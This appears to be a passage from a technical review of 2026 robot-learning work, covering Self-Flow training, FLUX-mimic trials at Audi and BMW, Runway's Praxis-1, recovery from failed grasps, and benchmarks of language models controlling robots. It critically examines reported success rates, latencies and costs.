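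A backbone for robots needs useful intermediate features as well as convincing videos, and ordinary flow matching does not guarantee those features. *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (Chefer, Esser and colleagues, 2026), a paper by BFL researchers, traces the problem to the training task. Training normally adds the same amount of noise to every small patch of an image or video, and a network can often clean up one patch by using the patches next to it, without representing the scene as a whole.

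Their method, Self-Flow, changes the task in two ways. First, the software draws two noise levels and applies one to a random selection of at most half the patches and the other to the rest. To restore the noisier patches, the network has to use information from the cleaner ones, which may be far away in the picture or at another moment in the video.

The second change brings in a teacher, which is a slowly updated average of the network's own earlier versions. The teacher receives the same video with every patch at the lower noise level, and so has more to go on. The network must predict the features in one of the teacher's deeper layers from its own noisier input. Suppose that heavy noise hides a hand but a cable beside it is fairly clear. To match the teacher's features, the network has to infer from the cable that something is pulling on it. The total error that training reduces is

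total error = denoising error + γ × feature error,

where γ sets how much the features count. Earlier methods took their target features from a separate model trained to recognize images. In Chefer and colleagues' video experiments, two of three such outside models made the results worse than no feature training at all, while Self-Flow improved on ordinary flow matching by about 6 percent on a standard measure of video quality.

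They also tested Self-Flow on simulated robot control. They fine-tuned two small models, one trained with Self-Flow and one with ordinary flow matching, on 73,500 robot recordings to predict video and actions together. After 30,000 steps, the ordinary model failed every attempt to open a drawer and place something inside, while the Self-Flow model sometimes succeeded. After 100,000 steps, the two were about equal at picking up a can and at opening and closing drawers, but the Self-Flow model was still clearly better at tasks with several objects or stages.

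BFL says that in these experiments Self-Flow reached a given success rate in half the training steps, and concludes that a robot needs less data. The experiments don't show that, because both models trained on the same 73,500 recordings and Self-Flow only needed fewer steps. BFL also says that FLUX-mimic combines this gain with mimic-video's tenfold saving, but no published test measures the two together.

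### FLUX-mimic and the work at Audi

FLUX-mimic keeps the basic design of mimic-video. The software makes one pass through the video model, and a smaller network turns that model's features into actions. The details changed a good deal. The table compares mimic-video on the company's robots with FLUX-mimic as Chisari and colleagues set it up for BMW.

| | mimic-video | FLUX-mimic |
|---|---|---|
| Video model | Cosmos-Predict2 | FLUX 3 |
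| Source of features | One layer | Every layer |
| Video model while learning actions | Frozen | Keeps learning, from video and actions |
| Cameras | One fixed | One fixed, two on the wrists |
| Length of video prediction | 56 frames, 11.2 s | 8 frames, 1.6 s |
| Length of action chunk | 45 actions, 3 s | 20 actions, 1.3 s |

In FLUX-mimic, the action network has as many layers as the backbone, and each of its layers draws on the matching backbone layer. Training gives equal weight to errors in the actions and in the predicted video, so the backbone has to keep predicting video well while it adapts to the robot.

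The much shorter predictions suit a robot that replans often. FLUX-mimic carries out only the first 8 of the 20 actions in a chunk before it switches to a new chunk. At the rate of the recordings, those 8 actions take about half a second.

FLUX-mimic's backbone takes less than 80 milliseconds on an RTX 5090 graphics card, and the whole robot reacts in 101 milliseconds, more than ten times as fast as mimic-video did on the previous generation of card. BFL credits a smaller backbone, which Self-Flow's better features made possible, and mimic's work on the software between cameras, model and motors. It does not describe how the 101 milliseconds was measured. If the robot finishes eight actions before using a new chunk, it could take half a second or more to respond to a part that moves just after the cameras have taken an image. The published figure is therefore more likely a typical delay through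 the system than a worst case.

Audi was the first named manufacturer to use FLUX-mimic. BFL says the factory work consists of sorting parts into trays, inserting electronic control units into tight fixtures, assembling components, and handling seals and cables. Christoph Schneider of the Audi Production Lab said the robots had done work with soft parts that would have been "simply impossible with conventional robotics". IT Brief UK reported that Audi had moved from evaluating the system to deploying it.

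None of the companies gave a success rate, a cycle time or the number of robots at Audi, so it is hard to tell whether "deploying" means regular production or a closely watched trial. In Robotics 24/7's *mimic robotics introduces FLUX-mimic, bringing frontier Video-Action Models to Audi factory floor* (2026), mimic's co-founder Stephan-Daniel Gravert said the partners wanted to prove that FLUX-mimic could meet the demands of real production lines, which suggests a trial.

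In July, the company told Robotics 24/7 that the model needs as little as 30 minutes of robot data for some tasks, where earlier methods needed 30 hours or more. That would be a sixtyfold reduction, far larger than the one in the mimic-video experiments.

BFL also wrote that FLUX-mimic recovers from missed grasps without having seen such recoveries in demonstrations, because the video model already contains knowledge of how objects behave. It gave no count of recoveries. The robots may well recover, but BFL described no comparison that could separate the video model's contribution from that of the demonstrations, and mimic had been deliberately recording corrections since mimic-one.

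### The BMW study

On November 11, 2026, Chisari and colleagues posted their preprint, which provides much better evidence. They work for mimic and BMW, so the test was not independent, but they describe the conditions in detail and report the weaker results as well as the strong ones.

The team began in car plants, where it identified about 40 jobs that people still do by hand. It dropped those that were too heavy, too intricate or too spread out for the robots and recorded 295.8 hours of the other 31. That total includes the nearly 77 hours of camera-glove footage, for which people also wore a camera on the chest to match the robot's fixed view. This footage covered 11 jobs for which the team had no robot recordings. The researchers did not train a version of the model without the glove footage, so its contribution is unknown.

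The four test operations were mounting a control unit on an aluminium bracket, inserting a control unit into a rigid fixture, moving foam strut covers from a bin into a row of slots, and clipping a cable into three holders on a door panel. The tests took place in a dedicated cell with even lighting and a plain background. Each policy made 20 attempts per operation, or 18 for the cable, spread evenly over set starting positions. An attempt failed if the robot was stuck at one stage for 30 seconds.

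FLUX-mimic had two competitors. One was a small policy trained separately for each operation, with a pretrained image model but no video model. The other was the real π0.5, which the team fine-tuned on the same operations using Physical Intelligence's published software. The success rates on the robot with dexterous hands were:

| Operation | Single-task policy | π0.5 | FLUX-mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
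| Control unit on bracket | 50% | 0% | 85% |
| Control unit in fixture | 35% | 30% | 85% |
| Foam strut covers | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| Cable on door panel | 55.6% | 5.6% | 61.1% |
| Average | 52.6% | 27.6% | 82.8% |

FLUX-mimic has a large lead over the single-task policy on both control-unit operations but a negligible one on the cable, where it succeeded 11 times and the single-task policy 10. A cable changes shape along its whole length as the robot pulls it, and video training should help with this kind of motion. The near-tie is therefore slight evidence against the theory, although 18 attempts are too few to conclude much.

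π0.5's poor results probably have more to do with hands than with video. Physical Intelligence trained it mainly on robots with two-finger grippers, and the team had to add a new, untrained output layer for the many joints of a dexterous hand. On the bracket task, π0.5 completed the early steps but failed at the precise final placement every time. On a second robot with ordinary grippers, it succeeded in 60 percent of attempts at each of the two control-unit tasks. FLUX-mimic succeeded in 50 percent on the bracket and 70 percent on the fixture, which also averages 60 percent.

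The two models also had different training data. FLUX 3 was trained on all of the industrial footage, including footage of the four test operations, while π0.5's published training data contained no industrial tasks. A manufacturer choosing between the two finished systems can still use the comparison as it stands. But it is a weaker test of whether video is a better foundation than images and text than the mimic-video experiments, which gave both kinds of model the same robot data.

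A more controlled experiment tested the video part of FLUX-mimic's training. The researchers trained two versions from the same backbone, one to predict video and actions and the other to predict only actions. On the strut covers, the first succeeded in all 20 attempts and the second in 13. Luck alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a hundred experiments. A plausible reason is that training only on actions gradually erases the features that made the backbone useful. The mimic-video design avoided this risk by freezing the backbone.

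For manufacturers, the most useful experiment was probably the one on training time. Chisari and colleagues trained all three policies to handle strut covers with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours of demonstrations, and gave each resulting policy 40 attempts. These are the success rates they state in the text:

| Demonstrations | Single-task policy | π0.5 | FLUX-mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.5% | 2.5% | 45% |
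| 2 hours | not stated | not stated | 77.5% |
| 8 hours | not stated | not stated | 95% |
| 32 hours | 70% | 82.5% | 92.5% |

Press reports picked out the result after two hours, 31 successes in 40 attempts. The preprint's text describes this as success on the full task, while the chart's caption describes it as success on the final stage. These should be the same if the robot has to complete the earlier stages to reach the last one. With 40 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 62 and 88 percent. The drop from 8 hours to 32 is a difference of one attempt, which is too small to be meaningful.

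These real-robot figures are roughly consistent with the tenfold claim. After two hours, FLUX-mimic did slightly better than the single-task policy did after 32, which suggests about a sixteenfold reduction in hours. It passed π0.5's 32-hour result between two and eight hours, a four- to sixteenfold reduction, with ten at the midpoint.

The check has the same weakness as the original claim. The hours include only the demonstrations for the policy, but the backbone had already trained on footage of this task. As MoveTheNeedle.news pointed out, it is still unknown how much demonstration data a robot would need for a job that is not in its video training. A factory could partly make up for this by filming its workers first, which is cheaper than teleoperation, but the team did not test how well that works for a new job.

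The 30-minute claim looks optimistic for a task like this one, because FLUX-mimic still failed in more than half of its attempts after an hour of demonstrations. The company said that the amount of demonstration time needed depends on the difficulty of the task, and simpler jobs may need less. But a production line would be unlikely to accept even the 95 percent success rate reached after eight hours if a person had to step in for every twentieth part.

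Chisari and colleagues give no completion times, so their study cannot show whether FLUX-mimic worked faster or slower than its teleoperators. A robot that took a minute to place a strut cover would score the same as one that took ten seconds, as long as it never got stuck for 30 seconds. Nothing in the published method would make the arms move faster than in the demonstrations. The speed measurements that mimic's work became known for later that month were of FLUX-mimic-x.

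## September to November 2026: Runway's Praxis-1 and recovery from failed actions

Runway, a New York company known for models that generate video, announced its first world action model, Praxis-1, in September 2026. Like mimic, Runway expects footage to replace much of the teleoperation that policies now need, but it lets anyone download the finished model. The announcement, *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), consisted largely of videos of robots at work. At the end of October, according to *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a Korean-language summary on the PyTorchKR forum, the company had still not published the model's size, a paper, a license or the weights (the trained values of the parameters). Runway released the weights on November 11, along with software for running and fine-tuning the model, under a license that permits commercial use.

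### Predicting video and actions together

Runway describes Praxis-1 as a mixture-of-experts diffusion transformer with 27 billion parameters. A diffusion transformer generates data by removing noise step by step, as mimic's networks do. A mixture of experts has several alternative parts and uses only some of them for any one computation, so the model can store more without becoming proportionally slower.

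In its announcements, Runway doesn't give the number of parameters in use at one time or the model's latency, which probably varies a good deal between machines. The weights take up 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. The RTX 5090, one of the graphics cards Runway lists as suitable, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so on that card the software has to compress the weights or load them in portions.

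Praxis-1 takes in camera images, the robot's state and a task, as FLUX-mimic does, but gets from video to movement in a different way. In mimic-video, as Pai and colleagues designed it, the software first computes the video model's features and then draws the actions from them:

features = video model(images, instruction, noise)

actions ~ p(actions | features, robot's state)

Here ~ means "drawn at random from", and p(a | b) is the probability of a given b. A model that predicts video and actions together draws both from a single distribution:

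(video, actions) ~ p(video, actions | images, instruction, robot's state)

A typical model of this kind starts with noise in place of both the coming images and the coming actions, and one network cleans up both together. At each step, the half-finished video and actions influence each other. When a robot could pick up a package equally well with either hand, mimic-video partly leaves the choice to the decoder. In a joint model, once the emerging video shows the left hand reaching out, the next step pushes the actions toward the left hand too, so the movements and the predicted images should match.

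Processing video at every step takes the network time. Yan and colleagues avoid this in Flex-π by letting the model compute actions alone. Runway doesn't say in its announcements whether Praxis-1 completes its video predictions while it controls a robot. FLUX-mimic falls between the two designs because it has a separate action network but trains its backbone on video and actions together.

Researchers have not settled on the best arrangement. Stanford's *OpenWAM* framework (2026) supports several ways of generating video and actions from one video backbone, as well as separately trained models that connect the two. Researchers agree more on why to start from video. Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* reports that the company trained its Cosmos 3 model on 348 million videos of real-world motion, but only 8 million action samples.

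### Does more video make a better policy?

The September announcement contained one measurement of the model's control of a robot. Runway trained models from scratch on different amounts of video, fine-tuned them, and measured how far from the target the robot placed an object. According to *Runway Praxis-1*, the average error fell from about 18 centimetres with 10 hours of video to about 16 with 1,000 hours. At 1,000 hours, the error was 16.1 centimetres for models trained on web video and 16.0 for models trained on video of teleoperated robots.

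Runway concludes that web video is as useful as teleoperated video for pretraining. The experiment supports this, at least at this scale, because a difference of one millimetre is well within the error bars from 93 pairs of evaluations. The result would be valuable because web video costs far less to collect. But all the models were fine-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot can learn a task without demonstrations of it.

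The company also argues that the main limit on a policy is now the amount of general video it can learn from. The evidence for this is much weaker. A hundredfold increase in video reduced the error by only two centimetres, or about 11 percent. If every further tenfold increase removed another centimetre, reaching an error of two centimetres would take 14 more tenfold increases, which is an impossible amount of footage. Larger models or better fine-tuning would have to provide most of the improvement.

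A policy could place many objects accurately and still have an average error of 16 centimetres, which sounds useless for factory work. If eight placements in ten ended two centimetres from the target and the other two ended 72 centimetres away because the robot dropped the object, the average would be 16. The announcement gave no success rates, so readers could not tell whether the policy was always inaccurate or was usually accurate but sometimes failed completely.

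### Trials on partners' robots

Three companies tried Praxis-1 on their own robots before the public release. Noble Machines used a legged humanoid, Standard Bots a six-axis industrial arm, and Ultra a two-armed warehouse packing robot. Runway reports that a single trained model adapted to all three robots with light fine-tuning.

Developers can fine-tune the whole model or use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights. LoRA can add the product of two matrices, one 4,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,000. Training then adjusts only 128,000 numbers, less than one percent of the layer's weight count.

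The most detailed results come from Noble Machines. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Robot Report, describes a trial with wooden planks. After learning from half an hour of examples, the robot picked up planks one at a time and put them in a container in all 15 attempts. It then cleared a disordered pile of planks that it had not seen before in 6 of 10 attempts.

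With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80 percent for single planks and anywhere from 31 to 83 percent for piles. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) attributes the results to Runway, so they are a developer's account of a partner's trial. They still lend some support to the idea that half an hour of examples can be enough for a simple job, which mimic had also said of its own model. The pile results show how much harder the same job becomes when the planks overlap and the robot has to keep going.

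The trial report includes no cycle times. Runway's September videos of the Noble Machines and Standard Bots robots run at twice normal speed, while its videos of its own tests run at normal speed. A viewer who didn't read the captions could easily conclude that the partners' robots worked faster.

### RoboLab-120 and FLUX 3 Action

Runway's main evidence for the released model is a simulation. RoboLab-120 is an Nvidia benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks. Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes RoboLab as a test of visual, relational and procedural skills. A robot might have to recognize an object by its color, find the one on the right, or carry out several steps in order. Runway gives these results for 1,200 attempts, an average of ten per task:

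| Model | Developer | Success rate | Approximate successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1 | Runway | 46.2% | 554 |
| FLUX 3 Action | Black Forest Labs | 42.9% | 515 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | Nvidia | 36.8% | 442 |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | 28.0% | 336 |

Praxis-1's lead over π0.5 is far too large to be luck. Its lead over FLUX 3 Action is only about 39 attempts. If all the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by that much roughly one time in ten. That chance is probably lower because both models faced the same tasks, but calculating it would require results for each task.

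FLUX 3 Action is BFL's own robot model, separate from FLUX-mimic, although both build on FLUX 3. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), published on September 22, says the model has seven billion parameters and was then the best on the RoboLab-120 leaderboard. According to the company, it ran up to 3.95 times as fast as the previous best open model, which was more than twice its size. Praxis-1, which has almost four times as many parameters, overtook it seven weeks later. A developer whose robot has to respond quickly might still prefer the smaller model, since Praxis-1's lead of 3.3 percentage points in simulation may matter less than a shorter delay.

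Other systems on the leaderboard scored higher than all four of these. Praxis-1 ranked fifth overall, and Le Fil Robotique's *Runway publie Praxis-1, un modèle d'action du monde à poids ouverts* (2026) reports that several closed models and general-purpose agents outscored it. Runway claims first place only among world action models and among open-source policies that turn images directly into movements.

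In another simulation, SimplerEnv, Runway fine-tuned Praxis-1 for a Google robot that was not in its training data. It succeeded in 80.0 percent of attempts, compared with 52.4 percent for RT-1, Google's original policy for the robot. This shows that the model can adapt to a new robot. But RT-1 dates from 2022, so the result is weak evidence of how Praxis-1 compares with current policies.

According to Le Fil Robotique, Runway acknowledges that Praxis-1 has trouble with objects that look alike, ambiguous instructions and long sequences of actions. In September, the company had said that policies trained on demonstrations alone fail with many near-identical objects, and had shown a video of Praxis-1 handling them. The video is consistent with the acknowledged weakness because it shows that the robot can succeed once, not how often it fails. Long sequences are difficult partly because they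 give the robot more chances to make mistakes it must recover from.

### The steps of a recovery

Suppose a robot has to put a battery three centimetres wide into a tray, but its fingers close beside the battery instead of around it. To recover, the robot has to detect the miss. One clue is that its fingers have closed completely instead of stopping three centimetres apart. A wrist camera may also show the battery still on the table. The fixed camera may not help while the hand blocks its view.

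The robot then has to determine how the scene has changed. The battery may be where it was, or the fingers may have knocked it over or pushed it against the wall of the tray. Going back to the original grasp position works only if the battery has not moved.

The right correction depends on that new state. If the battery is still standing, the robot can open its fingers, move back a little and try again. If the battery is against the wall, the robot may first have to slide it into the open. After a successful grasp, the robot must resume the task at the correct stage and check again that the battery is moving with the hand.

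Most policies have no separate component for any of these steps and keep predicting chunks of actions as they did before the failed grasp. Their predictions change after the failure only because the images and finger positions have changed.

LIBERO-Recover, a benchmark from September 2026, sorts robot failures into four levels by what recovery requires. According to Le Fil Robotique's *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), it contains more than 1,000 simulated scenarios based on the failures of leading robot models. At the lowest level, the robot can repeat the same action. At the next, it has to change the action, for example by grasping from another angle. The higher levels require it to restore the state of an object, such as a bottle that has fallen over, or of its surroundings.

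An ordinary success rate does not show how well a robot recovers, because it combines attempts that went smoothly with attempts that the robot rescued. If researchers also report how often the robot succeeded without any error, a simple formula separates the two:

recovery rate = (success rate − error-free success rate) ÷ (1 − error-free success rate).

The mimic-one tests from 2025 measured success both overall and without an error. On the bread task, the robot succeeded in 93.3 percent of attempts overall and 66.7 percent without an error. It therefore made an error in 33.3 percent of attempts and still succeeded in 26.6 percent of all attempts, a recovery rate of 80 percent. The same calculation gives 57 percent for the bottle and 29 percent for the battery. The battery task had the lowest recovery rate, even though it had the highest share of successes that followed an error.

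### Why policies stall

A policy trained only on successful demonstrations has few or no examples of a closed, empty gripper beside the object it was supposed to hold. The most similar training images may come from just after a good grasp, when the gripper was also closed and near the table. The policy may then lift the empty gripper, move it to the tray and open it there.

The robot may also stop moving after a miss. Many demonstrations contain pauses, and if the scene resembles one of them, the policy will predict a chunk in which the arm stays still. The next images look the same, so the next prediction is likely to be the same. The policies in this report usually work from the latest images or a few seconds of video, which may not show that the arm has been waiting for a minute. The random noise at the start of each prediction can sometimes, by chance, produce a different movement and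 free the robot.

The cost of being unable to recover grows quickly with the length of the task. If ε is the chance of a slip at each step, T is the number of steps and slips are rare, the average number of steps lost is approximately

without recovery: ε × T² ÷ 2

with recovery in k steps: ε × T × k.

If a task is twice as long, a robot therefore loses four times as many steps without recovery, but only twice as many with it. In a task of 500 steps with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip at each, a robot that never recovers will go wrong in 39 percent of attempts and lose an average of about 107 steps, slightly fewer than the approximation gives. A robot that can recover in 20 steps will lose an average of only about 10.

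### Training a robot to recover

The most direct remedy is to record corrections, either from staged failures, as mimic did, or by having a teleoperator step in while the policy is running, as Physical Intelligence did. Corrections recorded by stepping in match the mistakes the policy actually makes, which may differ from those an engineer would think of.

If a recording includes the operator missing the object and then picking it up, a policy that copies the whole recording learns to miss as well. The team can avoid this by starting the recording after the mistake, or by labeling the mistake as a poor action, as Physical Intelligence did.

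Corrections take up operators' time, and a real robot can break parts while it fails. Simulation avoids both problems. In *FailSafe* (2025), Lin, Duan and colleagues built a system that automatically creates failures in a simulator and pairs each one with corrective movements. They used these examples to fine-tune a model trained on images and text. The fine-tuned model helps the robot detect a failure and supplies the corrective movement, and the robot's policy doesn't have to change.

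This helper improved the performance of three existing vision-language-action models on several simulated tasks, with an average gain of 22.6 percent for the model that benefited most. The tests took place in the same kind of environment that had produced the training examples. A simulator may accurately represent a gripper in the wrong place but poorly represent how a soft seal slides out of it. The helper also has seven billion parameters, so running it often enough to catch a slip immediately takes considerable computing power.

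Video models may eventually provide another source of simulated failures. Runway reports a correlation of 0.95 between robot policies' results in its world model and in the real world. A correlation that high means the simulation predicts well which policies will do better. It does not establish that an object dropped in the generated video will bounce or roll as a real one would, which a robot would need in order to learn from the simulated failure.

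More frequent replanning shortens the delay before a correction. After a missed grasp, a robot running mimic-video may keep moving its empty hand until its three-second chunk ends, whereas FLUX-mimic's shorter cycle lets the robot turn back much sooner. But replanning helps only if the policy has learned how to respond to the new images; otherwise, it will predict the wrong movement more often.

### What is known about Praxis-1's recoveries

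There is good reason to expect a model trained on general video to recover better than one trained on demonstrations alone. Ordinary footage often shows people dropping things and picking them up again, while robotics teams often remove such moments from their recordings. Joint prediction might also help the robot detect failures. If the model predicts that a cup will rise with the gripper and the next image shows the cup still on the table, the mismatch indicates a missed grasp. Neither of Runway's announcements describes Praxis-1 as making this comparison.

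Video prediction could also make recovery harder. If the fine-tuning demonstrations contain only good grasps, the model may predict that the cup will move with the gripper even after a failed grasp, and generate movements based on that prediction. O'Shei considers it an open question whether models of this type will work reliably when unexpected contact between objects makes the visual prediction wrong.

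Praxis-1 drew notice in November 2026 for recovering from failed actions, but the observation is hard to assess. Neither the September announcement nor the November one mentions recovery. It is unclear who saw the robot recover, what had gone wrong, whether this happened in the teleoperation tests or in trials by Runway or a partner, and whether anyone counted the recoveries. Without a count of failures, even several recoveries would not show that Praxis-1 recovers more reliably than other models.

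The plank trial is the published result most likely to have involved recoveries, because the robot had to handle several planks in a row. However, its success rate is not enough to tell whether Praxis-1 recovered from missed grasps or seldom missed. If a pile contained ten planks, a robot that never recovered from a miss would need to grasp each plank correctly 95 percent of the time to clear six piles in ten. A robot that could try each plank a second time would need a success rate of only about 78 percent per grasp. Both rates are plausible given the earlier 15 successes.

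## October and November 2026: Language models controlling robots, and their speed

The policies from mimic and Runway learned their movements from robot recordings. General language models, the same ones people use for writing and programming, can also control robots. Researchers had used such models to write robot programs since at least 2023, but the idea drew much wider attention in the autumn of 2026. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with videos of the model building detailed three-dimensional designs. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) recounts that this raised the question of whether the model could also control a robot. The following week, an OpenAI employee, Thijs Simonian, connected it to a cheap robot arm and a set of paintbrushes, and after five tries it painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge.

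### How a language model controls a robot

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so other software has to turn its text into movement. Usually, this software sends the model a task description and the latest camera images. The model outputs the next step, such as moving the gripper to four centimetres above a block, as coordinates or a few lines of code. Conventional software then calculates the joint angles that will put the gripper there, a calculation called inverse kinematics. The arm moves, the cameras take new images, and the model uses them to check whether the step worked before it outputs the next one.

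*机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports two tests of Astra with 20 attempts each. Astra put a red block in a bowl 19 times, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess only twice. The block can be a centimetre off and still land in the bowl, while fitting the puzzle piece requires precise contact and control of force.

In July, before Astra's release, Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) had compared several ways of connecting a model to a robot. The model could command the robot directly, write a program to control it, give instructions to a pretrained policy, or train a policy of its own. The best model completed 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks when moving a simulated arm directly. Models did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action policy, although the pair still did slightly worse than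 the policy alone. The strongest models did help with tasks that the policy could not do by itself.

Writing code lets the model break a long job into pieces. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* gives the example of a model told to take a lift down. The model divides the job into pressing the button, lowering the arm and driving in, and uses programming and math tools for the first step. CaP-Agent0, the system in the study it covers, matched or beat code written by people on four of seven tasks.

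The form in which a model receives its choices also matters. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests with a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. When Astra chose movements based on images, it succeeded in 90 percent of attempts at a harder object-selection test, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software. When it had to pick from a menu of ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25 percent of attempts at an easier test. Text probably leaves out too much of what an image shows about where an object is.

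### Where the time goes

If a robot stands still while the model computes, then

task time = number of decisions × (thinking time + movement time).

Berman and colleagues report that models that answer without reasoning first give 0.2 to 0.4 answers per second. Keeping a legged robot on its feet takes about 83 commands per second, 200 to 400 times as many, so the researchers paused the simulation whenever the model was computing. According to 虎嗅网, when someone let Astra control a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands per second, the run lasted five seconds because the model could not keep up.

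A slow language model can still control an arm bolted to a table, because the arm will not fall over while it waits, but the arm will miss anything that moves. On a conveyor belt running at half a metre per second, a part travels between 1.25 and 2.5 metres while the model produces one answer, and about five centimetres in the time FLUX-mimic takes to react.

Models that reason before they answer take far longer. RoboColiseum, a simulation-based test, compared Astra with three other language models in October. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an account of the test on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes an experiment that removed parts of the control system one at a time. On tasks that tested how well it followed instructions, the complete system needed an average of 16.7 decisions and 32.5 minutes, or almost two minutes per decision, including the movement.

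One of the removed parts was the feedback on how far each movement had missed its target. Without it, the average rose to 35.6 decisions and 58.3 minutes, and the success rate fell from 90 to 80 percent. Each decision took slightly less time, about 1.6 minutes, so the whole delay came from the additional decisions. Giving the model better information can therefore shorten a task considerably, even if the model becomes no faster.

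Memory had a similar effect. In a small test with four layouts, the system put a block into a box in all four when it had a record of its earlier steps, and in two when it didn't. In the two failures, it lifted the block but then kept repeating the same failed placement, much as a policy without memory can stall after a missed grasp.

In the RoboColiseum results, all four language models did better than dedicated robot policies at following instructions and understanding spatial relations, but worse than a dedicated policy called Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, one model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after the researchers told it to hold the handles.

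An obvious response is to have the language model plan and a faster policy move the robot. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026), an AI-written summary of a research paper, describes such a system for tasks that depend on memory, such as finding an object again after it has been hidden. Astra chooses an intermediate goal, π0.5 works toward it while responding to new images, and a small third model checks whether the goal has been reached. Astra acts again only when the goal has been reached or a particular event occurs.

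The system made an average of 3.63 calls to Astra per episode, and an episode took 81 seconds. It succeeded in 79.1 percent of episodes, almost 35 percentage points more than the best published system that had no privileged information about the correct goals. The tasks differ from those in RoboColiseum, so the difference between half an hour and 81 seconds doesn't measure how much time the system saves. But a system that calls its slowest component four times will generally finish sooner than one that calls it at every step.

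### Artificial Analysis's tests on arms and a humanoid

In October, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published AA-Robotics v0.1, a test in which language models controlled physical robot arms in its laboratory. On November 25, it published AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, which used a simulated humanoid. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the robot as a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

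Each model first practiced a task five times. It could keep only the files it had written, such as notes and code, and it began each of ten scored episodes with a fresh copy of them. Those episodes had new rooms, lighting and layouts, and new details such as the melody the robot had to play on a toy piano. A complete success earned 100 points, and partial progress earned fewer.

| Model | Average score | Complete successes in 100 episodes |
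|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes account for 61 of its 71 points. The other ten come from partial credit on its 39 failures, which averaged about 26 points out of 100 each. A factory would usually count only the successes, since a person still has to deal with a part left halfway into its fixture.

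The tasks varied widely in difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor had brought. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack. No model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Cloth changes shape whenever a robot touches it, which makes its position hard to predict from a single image.

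The navigation results do not show how much models improved in the four months since July, when none of the models in Berman and colleagues' tests could make the same type of humanoid stand up from the floor. Standing up by controlling the joints and walking to a goal are very different tasks, and Berman and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the control interface.

### Playground's index and the cost of failures

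Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines many such tests into a single rating, the Robot Intelligence Index. It includes language models as well as dedicated robot policies. Differences in rating convert to odds:

odds that A outscores B on a benchmark = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) ÷ 400).

A rating lead of 120 points gives odds of about 2 to 1, and a lead of 400 gives 10 to 1. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2,051 on November 23, while π0, the leading policy of October 2024, had about 1,250. That gap of roughly 800 points gives odds of about 100 to 1.

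Playground calls the ninefold rise in the leader's odds over three months a ninefold increase in relative capability. That phrase is easy to misread, because a small difference in the share of tasks completed can produce very large odds. If one policy completes 60 percent of a benchmark's tasks and another completes 50 percent, the first completes only a fifth more tasks but may win almost every time if the benchmark is long enough. The odds are useful for ranking models, but a buyer also needs success rates and completion times.

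On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Results on precision tasks also improved sharply, after Playground had measured no progress on them in the year to August. More than half of the tasks on the five benchmarks still lack a policy that can do them reliably.

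The company attributes the jump to laboratories training their language models specifically for robots. Among 21 language models, those with better coding scores usually have better robot ratings, which makes sense for models that control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Training for robots would explain these gaps, although Playground says public results are not yet enough to identify the cause.

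Speed and cost remain the weak points. On the real robots of the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation by the model. These figures include the failures. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each success costs half an hour in total, an average attempt lasts only about three minutes and costs about $11.50:

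time per completed task = time per attempt ÷ success rate = 3 minutes ÷ 0.1 = 30 minutes.

The robot therefore spends most of the half hour on failed attempts. Toropov's episodes cost about $5 each, which is less than these attempts cost but of the same order of magnitude.

Playground's forecast uses the same arithmetic. If progress continues at the pace since September, the company expects the best model to finish nine in ten of these tasks within a year, at about three minutes and $12 per completed task. Attempts would be no faster or cheaper than now, but almost all would succeed. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would finish about a quarter of the tasks, at roughly 12 minutes per completed task.

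The fast forecast relies heavily on two releases, which are a weak basis for a yearly trend. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra together added 281 points to the rating in eight days, which multiplies the odds by five and is more than half of the three-month gain. But the forecast also assumes that the models will not get faster or cheaper, and either change would further reduce the cost of a completed task.

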